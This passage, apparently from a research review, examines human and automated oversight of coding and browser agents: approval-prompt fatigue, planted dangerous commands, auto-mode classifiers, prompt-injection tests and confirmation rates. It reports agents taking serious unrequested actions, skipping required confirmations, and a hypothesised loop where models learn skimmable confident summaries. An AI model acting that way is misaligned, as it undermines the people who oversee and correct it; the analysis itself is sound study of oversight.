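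More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which fits He and colleagues' finding that people with more experience of AI assistants were no better at supervising one. If the same holds for browsing, someone who knows the booking site well should be a better reviewer than someone who uses web agents every day.

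Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they didn't, though the longer time includes fixing the code. They also went without typing for 62% of the time when they resolved the defect and 43% when they didn't, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures attention by counting clicks and key presses could therefore misclassify more careful reviewers as idle.

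Halfway through, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. Their success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. They checked about as often as before, but their checks exposed more defects, and they more often understood what they saw. Some of the improvement may come from practice.

Success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the billing task, so the 39% isn't a general rate for missed errors. Participants also reviewed finished code, as in a confirm-at-end design, rather than approving the agent's actions one at a time.

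### One dangerous command among many safe ones

The largest experiment on approving individual actions also comes from coding. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They coded in an environment built for the study with an agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured.

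Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automated check that reviews each command in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers had blocked 6 of the 116 it let through, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

These reviewers did much worse than the one in Turan's model, who makes no mistakes at first and still catches 20% of dangerous actions when exhausted. Fatigue can't explain most of their misses, because about five in six approved the command even early in the session, and it may not explain the whole decline either. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers each of the two rates is based on or whether it chose at random when to make the swap. Testers who got through 50 prompts before the dangerous one may have been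 faster and less careful from the start.

Anthropic published the experiment to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in a low score for human reviewers. The scores also leave out false alarms, so a reviewer who refused every command would score 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or auto mode blocked in this experiment.

It is also unclear whether the testers overlooked the danger or didn't care about it, since the code wasn't their own and deleting files in a test environment harms nobody. At the end of Yan's study, participants went through a list of the actions the assistant had executed and marked each one as fine, unwanted or unclear, which helps to distinguish the two explanations. Anthropic doesn't mention asking its testers a similar question. On the other hand, people may be more careful than usual when they know that someone is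 evaluating them, and Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary work, although most of the requested actions are probably safe.

Reviewers can catch many more threats when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught about two thirds of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that were also supposed to be obvious threats.

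About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew that someone was testing them. They also chose to play, and some had found the game through a forum for programmers, so they may have been more interested in security than the testers were. The game and the paid coding job differ in too many ways to say how much of the large gap between players and testers comes from expectation. Vigilance also led some players to block safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. A user whose web agent is right 99% of the time is in a situation much more like that of Anthropic's testers than that of the players.

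Neither experiment involved web agents. People may catch more errors in a browser, because "pay 200 dollars" is easy to understand, while judging a shell command takes technical knowledge. But a web agent's confirmation prompt may not show the error, as with the wrong check-in date.

A check before a payment can be worthwhile even when users catch this few errors. In the earlier example, the agent had a 2% chance of error and a ten-second check cost about 8 cents. If the user notices half the errors, the check is worthwhile when a mistake costs more than about 8 dollars. This threshold rises to about 25 dollars at a catch rate of 17%, and to just over 80 dollars at 5%. The 200-dollar booking is above all three thresholds. In most other steps of the task, a mistake would cost less than 8 dollars, at least when it is easy to undo.

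### Inattention, and risky steps that look routine

People may miss an error because they aren't looking, or because they look and see nothing unusual. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described inattention as partly a choice. They checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. One said that even a long exchange could be mindless if their own replies were mostly "yes", "no" and requests to fix something. Users give similar replies when they confirm an agent's actions step by step. Others noticed their inattention only afterwards, including one who was alerted by a reference to a nonexistent article.

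In the experiment, visible failures seemed to have a similar but brief effect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task just before had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the visible failure and the silent defect. A single success may have been enough to restore their trust. However, the 1 of 11 result comes from only six people, and across all sequences participants did about equally well before a visible failure (39%) and after one (40%).

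If software could tell when a user had stopped paying attention, it could pause or ask differently. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements with smart glasses and their heart rate and breathing with a watch, but none of these signals reliably predicted who would catch a defect. Participants' ratings of their own confidence were no better. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed another rated their checking almost a point higher, on a five-point scale, in the task where they succeeded.

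More attention doesn't help much if the risky step looks like all the others. Asking fewer questions would tire the user less, but each question would still have to show what could be wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that systems explain what a passed test does and doesn't establish and point out untested requirements, but they haven't tried this.

For the hotel booking, the prompt before payment could show the date the user asked for beside the date now selected. The user would then only have to compare July 4 with July 9, and would not need to remember to check the calendar. The software would have to read the selected date from the page. If it took the date from the agent's log, it would display July 4 twice and make the user more confident in the wrong booking, a risk illustrated by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' green check marks.

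## What usage records and interviews show about approving every action

The largest records of people approving an agent's actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, it asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. In ordinary work, users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's announcement that an automated check would replace most of the prompts. Yet users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans.

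Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users click through the prompts by reflex. It also acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate would be unsurprising.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

If an agent is usually right, a careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same approval rate. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposed actions should be refused. A reviewer who reads everything refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 actions at random also approves 97%, but stops only about one of the bad ones. A perfect reviewer would approve about 95% to 99% of the steps proposed by desktop and browser agents, given the reliability estimated earlier.

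The 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't show that users review plans more carefully than single commands, because a plan contains many decisions. Suppose users object to 3% of individual decisions and reject a plan if they object to anything in it. They would then reject $1 - 0.97^{16}$, or about 39%, of plans that contain 16 independent decisions. Users also reject some plans as a matter of taste, much as Magentic-UI's users edited plans to add their own preferences.

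Plans also give users more to object to than most approval prompts do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. The survey also cites Anthropic's figure that a sandbox, an isolated environment where commands can run without approval, cuts Claude Code's prompts by 84%. If all the refusals fell among the other 16%, users would be refusing almost one in five of the requests that a sandbox can't make harmless. Anthropic's announcement doesn't break down refusals by risk, so this is only a possibility, but users may refuse riskier requests much more often than the overall rate suggests.

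Better evidence of inattention comes from the experiment in which 1,053 testers mostly approved a planted dangerous command, and from self-reports. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher.

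About 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of requests they didn't expect. If they do, the 97% would be an average of many requests that people barely read and a few that they do read. Reading selectively is a reasonable use of limited attention if dangerous requests stand out. The planted command was supposed to stand out, yet most testers approved it, so people probably overestimate how well they notice the exceptions.

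### Users who switch the questions off

Many users of Claude Code avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic published these figures for June 2026:

| Standing permission | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |
| Those who allowed every shell command | 5% |
| Those who allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python | 43% |
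| Users who had ever switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with the prompts switched off | 25% |

Anthropic considers an interpreter rule practically the same as allowing everything, since a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

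These choices also affect the approval rate. The 97% excludes sessions without prompts and commands that a rule already allows. The remaining prompts go to users who still accept being asked, and fewer of them concern the most routine commands. Both effects should raise the share of refusals, yet it fell from 7% to 3% between the two accounts. The fall could be due to better models or a stronger habit of approving, but Anthropic doesn't say which.

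One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues in an interview that without blanket approval, "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Others gave blanket approval but kept certain tools or credentials off limits. In the survey, 22.4% of respondents refused to give blanket approval at all.

A standing permission can allow actions that the user who set it would refuse if asked. In the same survey, 61.7% said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it administrator rights. A rule that allows any Python program also allows one that reads a file of passwords. The survey and Anthropic's records cover different people, but such rules are so common that many users who would refuse such access have probably written one.

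People who set rules before they tire of approval prompts seem more cautious. As Salerno and colleagues point out, when participants in Yan's experiment could set standing rules for a simulated assistant, they set most of them to "ask". This didn't protect them much, since their rules blocked less unwanted behaviour than asking about every action did, and most of the unwanted actions went ahead because a person approved them at the prompt.

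Switching the prompts off has led to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that the user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let all actions run without asking. In 31 the prompt gave too little information, and a few reports involved both problems. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The paper concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. That is plausible, but reports of damage can't show how much riskier it is to work without prompts, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

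Approval prompts fail to stop some harmful actions in real projects, as they do in experiments. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. The rate was 2.4% in flagged sessions with the automated check. The comparison is weak because a model graded the harm and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

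### Why auto-approval and interruptions rise together

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users were more likely to let the agent run with full auto-approval, but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

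Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they rarely need to interrupt the agent. Auto-approval removes that prompt, leaving them to interrupt instead. A shift from approving actions to watching the agent therefore raises the rates of both auto-approval and interruption. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way.

The shift is probably not the whole explanation. Let $a$ be the share of turns that users interrupt when they approve actions one by one, and $b$ the share when they auto-approve. If experience changed only how often people used each mode, and sessions had equally many turns, then

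$$0.8a + 0.2b = 5\%, \qquad 0.6a + 0.4b = 9\%.$$

The solution is $a = 1\%$ and $b = 21\%$, so interruptions would have to be 21 times as common with auto-approval, which seems extreme. More likely, experienced users also interrupt more often within each mode. Anthropic suggests that they have a better sense of when to step in and may attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, they interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others stopped it because they already had what they needed (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). If these shares hold for experienced users, those users interrupt to give context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

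The experienced users may also have been more willing to auto-approve from the start. The auto-approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the increase may come from people discovering how to change the setting, because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time.

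*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate of interruption in an independent collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions, most of them with Claude Code, that open-source developers had agreed to share. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back against the agent's output in 45.7%, for instance by correcting it or reporting a failure. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in what users saved to their projects.

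The agents in these sessions took about nine actions per user message, which may be why users objected to the result much more often than they refused single actions. A developer can find each of nine commands acceptable and still dislike the combined result. The 45.7% is approximate, because the people who shared their sessions were early adopters and a language model classified the pushback, but users evidently can approve almost every action and still be dissatisfied with the work.

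Anthropic concludes from its own figures that a rule requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells the agent and gains from fewer interruptions, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It also counted interruptions, not harm prevented, so its figures can't test the claim about safety.

### How developers say they oversee agents

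Interviews can show what people do when they aren't answering approval prompts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Nearly all of them used agents several times a week. The developers set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, planned the work with the agent, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it worked.

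One reason was that the developers divided large jobs into small pieces. The agent finished each piece quickly, and the developer checked it before assigning the next. This resembles a checkpoint design, except that users create the checkpoints through how they assign the work. It also avoids a problem some developers had when they intervened partway through a task. One said that redirecting the agent didn't get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

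To save time in review, developers skimmed, treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. Relying on tests looks risky given how many silent defects the programmers missed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Relying on plans is risky too, because agents depart from them. Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that developers take these shortcuts because nobody could read everything an agent produces, not because they are lazy.

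How much the developers checked depended on the job. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same large company as the researchers, so the sample leans towards one workplace. Most tasks were also small, and developers would probably find it harder to leave the agent unwatched on longer ones.

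### What people want from a web agent

Little of this evidence concerns browsing. One exception is *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Twenty employees of a large technology company gave instructions to what they thought was a web agent, but a researcher in another room was moving the mouse. About half the participants used a holiday rental site, and the others shopped online. The researcher completed some tasks correctly, chose a wrong option in one and got stuck in a loop in another. Further tasks involved spending money or contacting someone.

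Participants wanted to be able to see the agent's actions but generally agreed that they wouldn't watch all of them in real life, because the agent would then save them little time or energy. They insisted on confirming anything irreversible. One wanted the agent to log in, add the payment method and do everything else up to the final click before asking. Another thought people would soon let an agent pay for a pizza without asking, though not for something expensive. They were describing an agent that asks for confirmation only above a certain level of risk, which rises as the user gains confidence.

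They also wanted to hear about decisions their instructions had left open. One wanted the agent to report whenever it had to choose, but had no interest in being told "there's only one button and I'm clicking on it". A check only on irreversible actions would miss many of these choices.

Participants wanted more confirmation on sites they didn't know, even when little was at stake. One said that when registering a bus card for the first time, they would want the agent "to go step by step". This is the best case for step-level confirmation in the interviews. But the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study trusted the agent most readily where they knew least. A person who has never registered a bus card may feel safer approving each step and still be unable to tell when one is wrong.

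The participants described what they would want, but the study didn't measure whether they would read the confirmations they asked for. Salerno and colleagues' respondents also wanted control over deletions and passwords, but a third of them had still become less careful.

User complaints also suggest that agents should ask before serious actions. *Babysitting AI Agents* used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and sorted the 6,623 failures it found into 23 categories. The agent did something consequential without asking in 4.2% of these failures, and asked when it should have gone ahead in 1.2%. In another 11.5%, it departed from the expected course of work, such as an approved plan.

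The Reddit counts don't show how often each failure happens. They didn't correlate with the failures that 73 experienced users said they had met. Their severity ratings are more useful. Participants gave needless questions an estimated 1.9 out of 5, one of the lowest scores, and rated security bypasses worst, at 4.2. They also expected more severe failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the categories).

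That seems to favour asking too often over asking too seldom, though participants rated each scenario by itself. One needless question is a trivial annoyance, but eighteen in a row would take over two minutes at the pace of Yan's participants, and may lead the user to switch the prompts off. Also, most of the Reddit posts came from communities about coding or running language models, where permission prompts are familiar.

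### Whether overseeing wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight needs, and that this longer-term damage is worse than fatigue, which passes after a break. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging more actions than they can read, so approving becomes automatic. Because the agent does the work, users get less practice at it and lose track of where it stands. They are then poorly prepared to recognise a rare, serious error. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators become less able to take over as a system does more by itself, which she called an irony of automation.

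They add that careless approvals could make the agents worse. If a company trains a model using approval as a sign of success, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the model learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users then check the work even less, and their approvals become less informative.

Their remedies include having users write down their own decision before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, and planting known errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI.

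One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is running. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but say that reading explanations takes attention that users are already short of, and that explanations can be wrong. The misleading green check marks that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe support this.

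The argument is weaker where it predicts lasting decline. Some of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and much of its evidence about agents comes from interviews and users' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop through training as a possibility, but they did not observe it. Studies of supervision give mixed support. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than new users do. In the experiments described earlier, people with more experience of AI tools were no better at supervising an agent, but the experiments did not follow them over time to see whether they had declined.

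It is also unclear how much the argument counts against step-level confirmation, since a user who sees only the finished booking loses touch with the task even more than one who approves ten steps. The guide described earlier, which leaves the clicking to the user, should preserve the skill better than either. The remedies, such as planted errors and compulsory breaks, suit an employee who reviews agents all day, but few people would accept them while booking a holiday.

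### From coding to browsing

Approval rates would probably be at least as high for a web agent that asks before every step. Claude Code doesn't ask before it reads or searches files, so its 97% approval rate already excludes much of the routine work. The web agent would ask even before scrolling. These extra prompts would be harmless, so users would have even less reason to read each prompt.

The move from approving to interrupting may not transfer so well to web agents. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it and compare versions before releasing it. One practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' study relied on backups and on Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files, to undo an agent's mistakes. A web agent's user can't undo a payment or a sent message this way. Interrupting works only if the user notices the problem before the final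 click, and the people in Cheng and colleagues' study didn't expect to be watching.

Irreversible actions may also make up a larger share of a browsing task than of agent work overall. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, about half of them for software engineering, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. In the hotel booking, one step in ten is irreversible. Asking the user before each irreversible action would therefore interrupt the booking only once, but that is more often per step than in the sample.

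People who use web agents may form habits more slowly than programmers do. Someone who gives an agent one task a week would need more than 14 years to reach 750 sessions, so most people may keep behaving more like the new users in Anthropic's study, who mostly approved actions one at a time. Web agent users may also vary more than programmers, and recordings of people browsing with CowPilot show distinct styles of intervening.

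Standing permissions can also be used for web agents, but they keep their main weakness. "Don't ask again on this site" resembles the rule that allows any Python program, because the same site contains the search box and the payment button. A user who grants it after approving several harmless searches has not indicated whether the agent may make payments. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may reflect fatigue.

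## When current browser products ask for confirmation

OpenAI and Anthropic both let users give a browser agent standing permission for a website, but OpenAI's agent still asks before a payment, and Anthropic's still asks before it downloads a file or enters sensitive information. Google's agent shows the user a plan first and asks again before certain actions. All three companies therefore rely mainly on asking before riskier actions. Only Anthropic documents a setting in which the agent asks before every action, and in 2026 the company made an automated check the default instead.

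### Operator and its successors

An early example is Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released as a research preview in January 2025. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. Operator had to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI trained it to refuse banking transactions and share trading. On email sites and others where a mistake could do more damage, a "watch mode" paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Users also had to take over the browser to enter passwords and payment details, according to *Introducing Operator*.

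OpenAI first ran the model without these safeguards on 100 typical requests, and it made 13 errors. Eight took a few minutes to reverse. The other five were more serious, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI states that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%, but it doesn't give the calculation. Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, so OpenAI seems to assume that users stop nearly every error they are asked about. If they stop half, as in the earlier payment example, the reduction would be about 46%.

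OpenAI gave Operator a new model in May 2025. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browsing with a research tool and kept watch mode. It launched its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025 and closed it on 9 August 2026. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI brought many of Atlas's features to its Chrome extension, which can fill in forms and send messages on sites where the user is already signed in. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, can also use a browser, either inside the desktop app or on a remote computer (a "cloud browser").

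Unlike watch mode, the cloud browser lets the agent carry on after users turn off their phone or computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent continues until it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

### What each agent asks about

The table compares the cloud browser with the rules in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

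| | ChatGPT cloud browser | Claude in Chrome | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | Asks about each new website | Depends on the mode | Asks the user to approve a plan |
| Asks before | Bookings, payments and other commitments that are hard to reverse | Entering sensitive information, granting authorizations, changing permission settings | Sending messages, submitting forms, changing data, scheduling events, opening sensitive financial or health sites |
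| Leaves to the user | Signing in, and steps where it gets stuck | Purchases and new accounts, which it refuses | May hand over final payments, accepting terms and creating accounts |
| Refuses | No list, but it may restrict some actions | Purchases, trades, permanent deletions and others | Harmful requests and those outside its intended purpose |
| User's choice | Always ask, auto approve or always allow, for websites only | Manual, Auto or Skip, for actions | Browsing on or off |

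OpenAI keeps permission for a website separate from permission for an action. Even if a user has chosen "always allow" for a website, the agent asks before making a payment. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* has the fullest list of actions that require confirmation: sharing personal information, buying, deleting data, changing account permissions and sending messages. Before the agent shares sensitive information, it has to explain what it will send, where and why, even if the user has already approved the website or the task. To guard against prompt injection, the agent can't treat text on a website as approval.

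By default, the desktop app's browser also asks before using a new site, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, written before the October upgrade, describes similar rules. Users could switch off the questions about websites, a choice that OpenAI labelled "Elevated Risk", but they couldn't give standing permission to read their browsing history.

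Claude in Chrome has three modes. In Manual, Claude asks first. In Auto, an automated check reviews each action and Claude asks only when needed. In Skip, Claude acts without asking and without an automated check. Manual works differently in the extension's two side panels. In the classic panel, the user approves a plan and Claude works within it, asking again only before sensitive actions. In the newer panel, which runs as a session of Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork, Claude makes no plan and asks before each action. This is step-level confirmation, although the user can end most of the questions by choosing "Allow all for this website".

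Anthropic's rules are not entirely consistent. According to the description of Skip mode, Claude never pauses, but according to a separate list, it asks before entering sensitive information in every mode. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists entering sensitive information as an action Claude confirms with the user, and entering sensitive data as one it may not take at all. A user who wants Claude to fill in a medical form can't tell from these rules whether it will ask, refuse or go ahead.

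Google uses different mechanisms to decide when Chrome's agent needs confirmation. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that Chrome checks each site against a fixed list and asks before the agent opens a banking or medical site on it. Chrome also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password. It recognises purchases and consequential messages less reliably, and Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before these. Google warns users that Gemini might buy something without permission, or ask them to take over a step it could normally do.

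Chrome has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the proposed action but not the web page, so text planted on the page can't influence it directly. This also limits the errors it can catch. For example, if the user wanted July 4, the critic could catch the agent proposing July 9 by mistake, but it would miss the calendar selecting July 9 after the agent proposed July 4, because the description would match the user's request.

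Gemini Spark, another Google agent, can use Chrome to carry out tasks. Pressing "Stop" in Chrome's side panel ends the browsing in that window, but Spark may continue in a remote browser or with another tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press "Stop" in Spark's own text box.

In the hotel booking, ChatGPT would ask before opening a new booking site, before making the payment, and probably before sending the guest's details. Gemini would ask the user to approve a plan, to confirm before it submits the form, and to confirm or complete the payment. Claude in Auto mode might ask about the guest's details and would leave the payment to the user. These rules don't require any of the three to ask about the check-in date. Claude in the newer panel's Manual mode would ask, but the user would still have to notice July 9 on the next page.

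Letting users make the payment themselves may protect them better than asking them to approve it. A user who pays is likely to see the site's summary of the booking, including the dates, while one who confirms in a chat may read only the agent's description. None of the experiments described earlier compared the two approaches.

### How often the agent asks when it should

OpenAI has published tests of how often its models ask for confirmation when its rules require it. The first test had 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI (2025) repeated it for Operator's second model, and the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) report later results.

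| Agent or model | Cases | Asked when required | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with GPT-4o, January 2025 | 607 | 92% | not given | not given |
| Operator with o3, May 2025 | same test | 94% | 100% | not given |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | not given | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | not given | 94% | 100% | 98% |

The agents almost always asked before making payments, when confirmation is most valuable. They took risky actions in general without asking in about one of every 11 to 17 cases. In the first test, this would mean about 49 missed confirmations if each task required one.

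The small differences between the rows don't show a trend. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent, it also scored both versions of Operator again and got 90.8% and 92.1%, slightly less than before. It considered ChatGPT agent's 91.0% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures came from faults in the test. OpenAI introduced a new version of the test in 2026, so the last row isn't comparable with the others. GPT-5.5's 98% for high-stakes messages is below the 100% of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but without the number of cases it is impossible to tell whether the drop was due to chance. GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-6 Astra, so its rates may not apply to current products.

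These tests count the times a model fails to ask for confirmation when it should, but not the times it asks needlessly, so a model that asked before every click would score 100%. They also don't measure whether a person who was asked would notice the mistake. Google's and Anthropic's guides to their browser agents give no comparable rates, and Google promises only that Gemini "aims to ask".

A rate for one model may not apply to every app built on it. Until March 2026, OpenAI trained a single set of confirmation rules into its models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes training the model to follow rules supplied in its instructions instead. OpenAI can now correct a rule without retraining the model, and developers can write their own rules for their apps. The same design could let users set stricter rules for themselves, but OpenAI did not offer this at launch.

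### Automated review becomes the default

Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing the user's approval with automated review. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced this as a research preview, meant as a safer alternative to switching off the prompts. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Users who have already chosen another default in Claude Code can keep it.

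The browser extension defaults to Auto, at least in its newer side panel. The panel is available on the Max, Ultra and Team plans and is coming to Pro. Enterprise users get it once an administrator enables Cowork in the cloud.

The automated check is a classifier. In Claude Code, it looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive, or reach outside the user's own environment. A separate check scans web pages, files and other incoming content for planted instructions. Safe actions go ahead without confirmation. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The browser extension also goes back to asking about each step if Claude is repeatedly blocked.

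Auto mode also limits the broad standing permissions described in the previous section. While it is on, Claude Code ignores a rule that allows any Python program, because it would let commands bypass the classifier. Narrower rules still apply. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, remain blocked even if the user asks for them. To proceed, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

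The review also has drawbacks. In Chrome, Auto uses more of the user's allowance than the other modes. The classifier can also block harmless actions or allow risky ones, especially when the user's request is ambiguous. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. Anthropic reduced the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7% in tests with artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research.

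Anthropic's results on prompt injection are stronger, but they are limited evidence of how much the classifier helps. Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate was 0.09%. The models resisted nearly all the attacks without the classifier, so it could add little protection. Trajectory Labs also used its own connection to Chrome, so the test didn't cover the safeguards in Anthropic's extension.

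Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, agreed that constant approval doesn't work but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He gave the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a harmless-looking command that secretly sends away the user's data. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic applies the same principle to browsing when it advises using a separate browser profile without access to bank or health accounts. OpenAI's cloud browser partly provides this separation by default because it doesn't share the sign-ins on the user's own device.

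### The comparison of flagged sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval involved serious unrequested harm, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. The sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model rated the severity of harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 or above counted as serious, and also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

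These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose users run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag 100 of the manual ones and 300 of the automatic ones. The same percentages would mean about six harmful sessions with manual approval and seven with auto mode. Auto mode would lose its advantage if Anthropic's systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions, so readers can't rule this out.

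Auto mode was also optional at the time, so users with riskier work may have kept manual approval. Anthropic doesn't say whether the model counted a click on "approve" as asking for an action. If it didn't, some of the 6.3% could be actions that users had knowingly approved. The comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing more harm, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment, in which people and the classifier judged the same commands.

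Anthropic still recommends human oversight for some tasks, rather than relying only on the classifier. It advises developers to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service. For browsing, it advises users to watch closely, or consider switching to Manual, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. Anthropic also holds users responsible for whatever Claude does in their browser, and Google's terms for Gemini similarly hold users responsible, even for unexpected purchases. Under automated review, users can therefore be responsible for actions they weren't asked to approve.

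## Systems that choose when to ask

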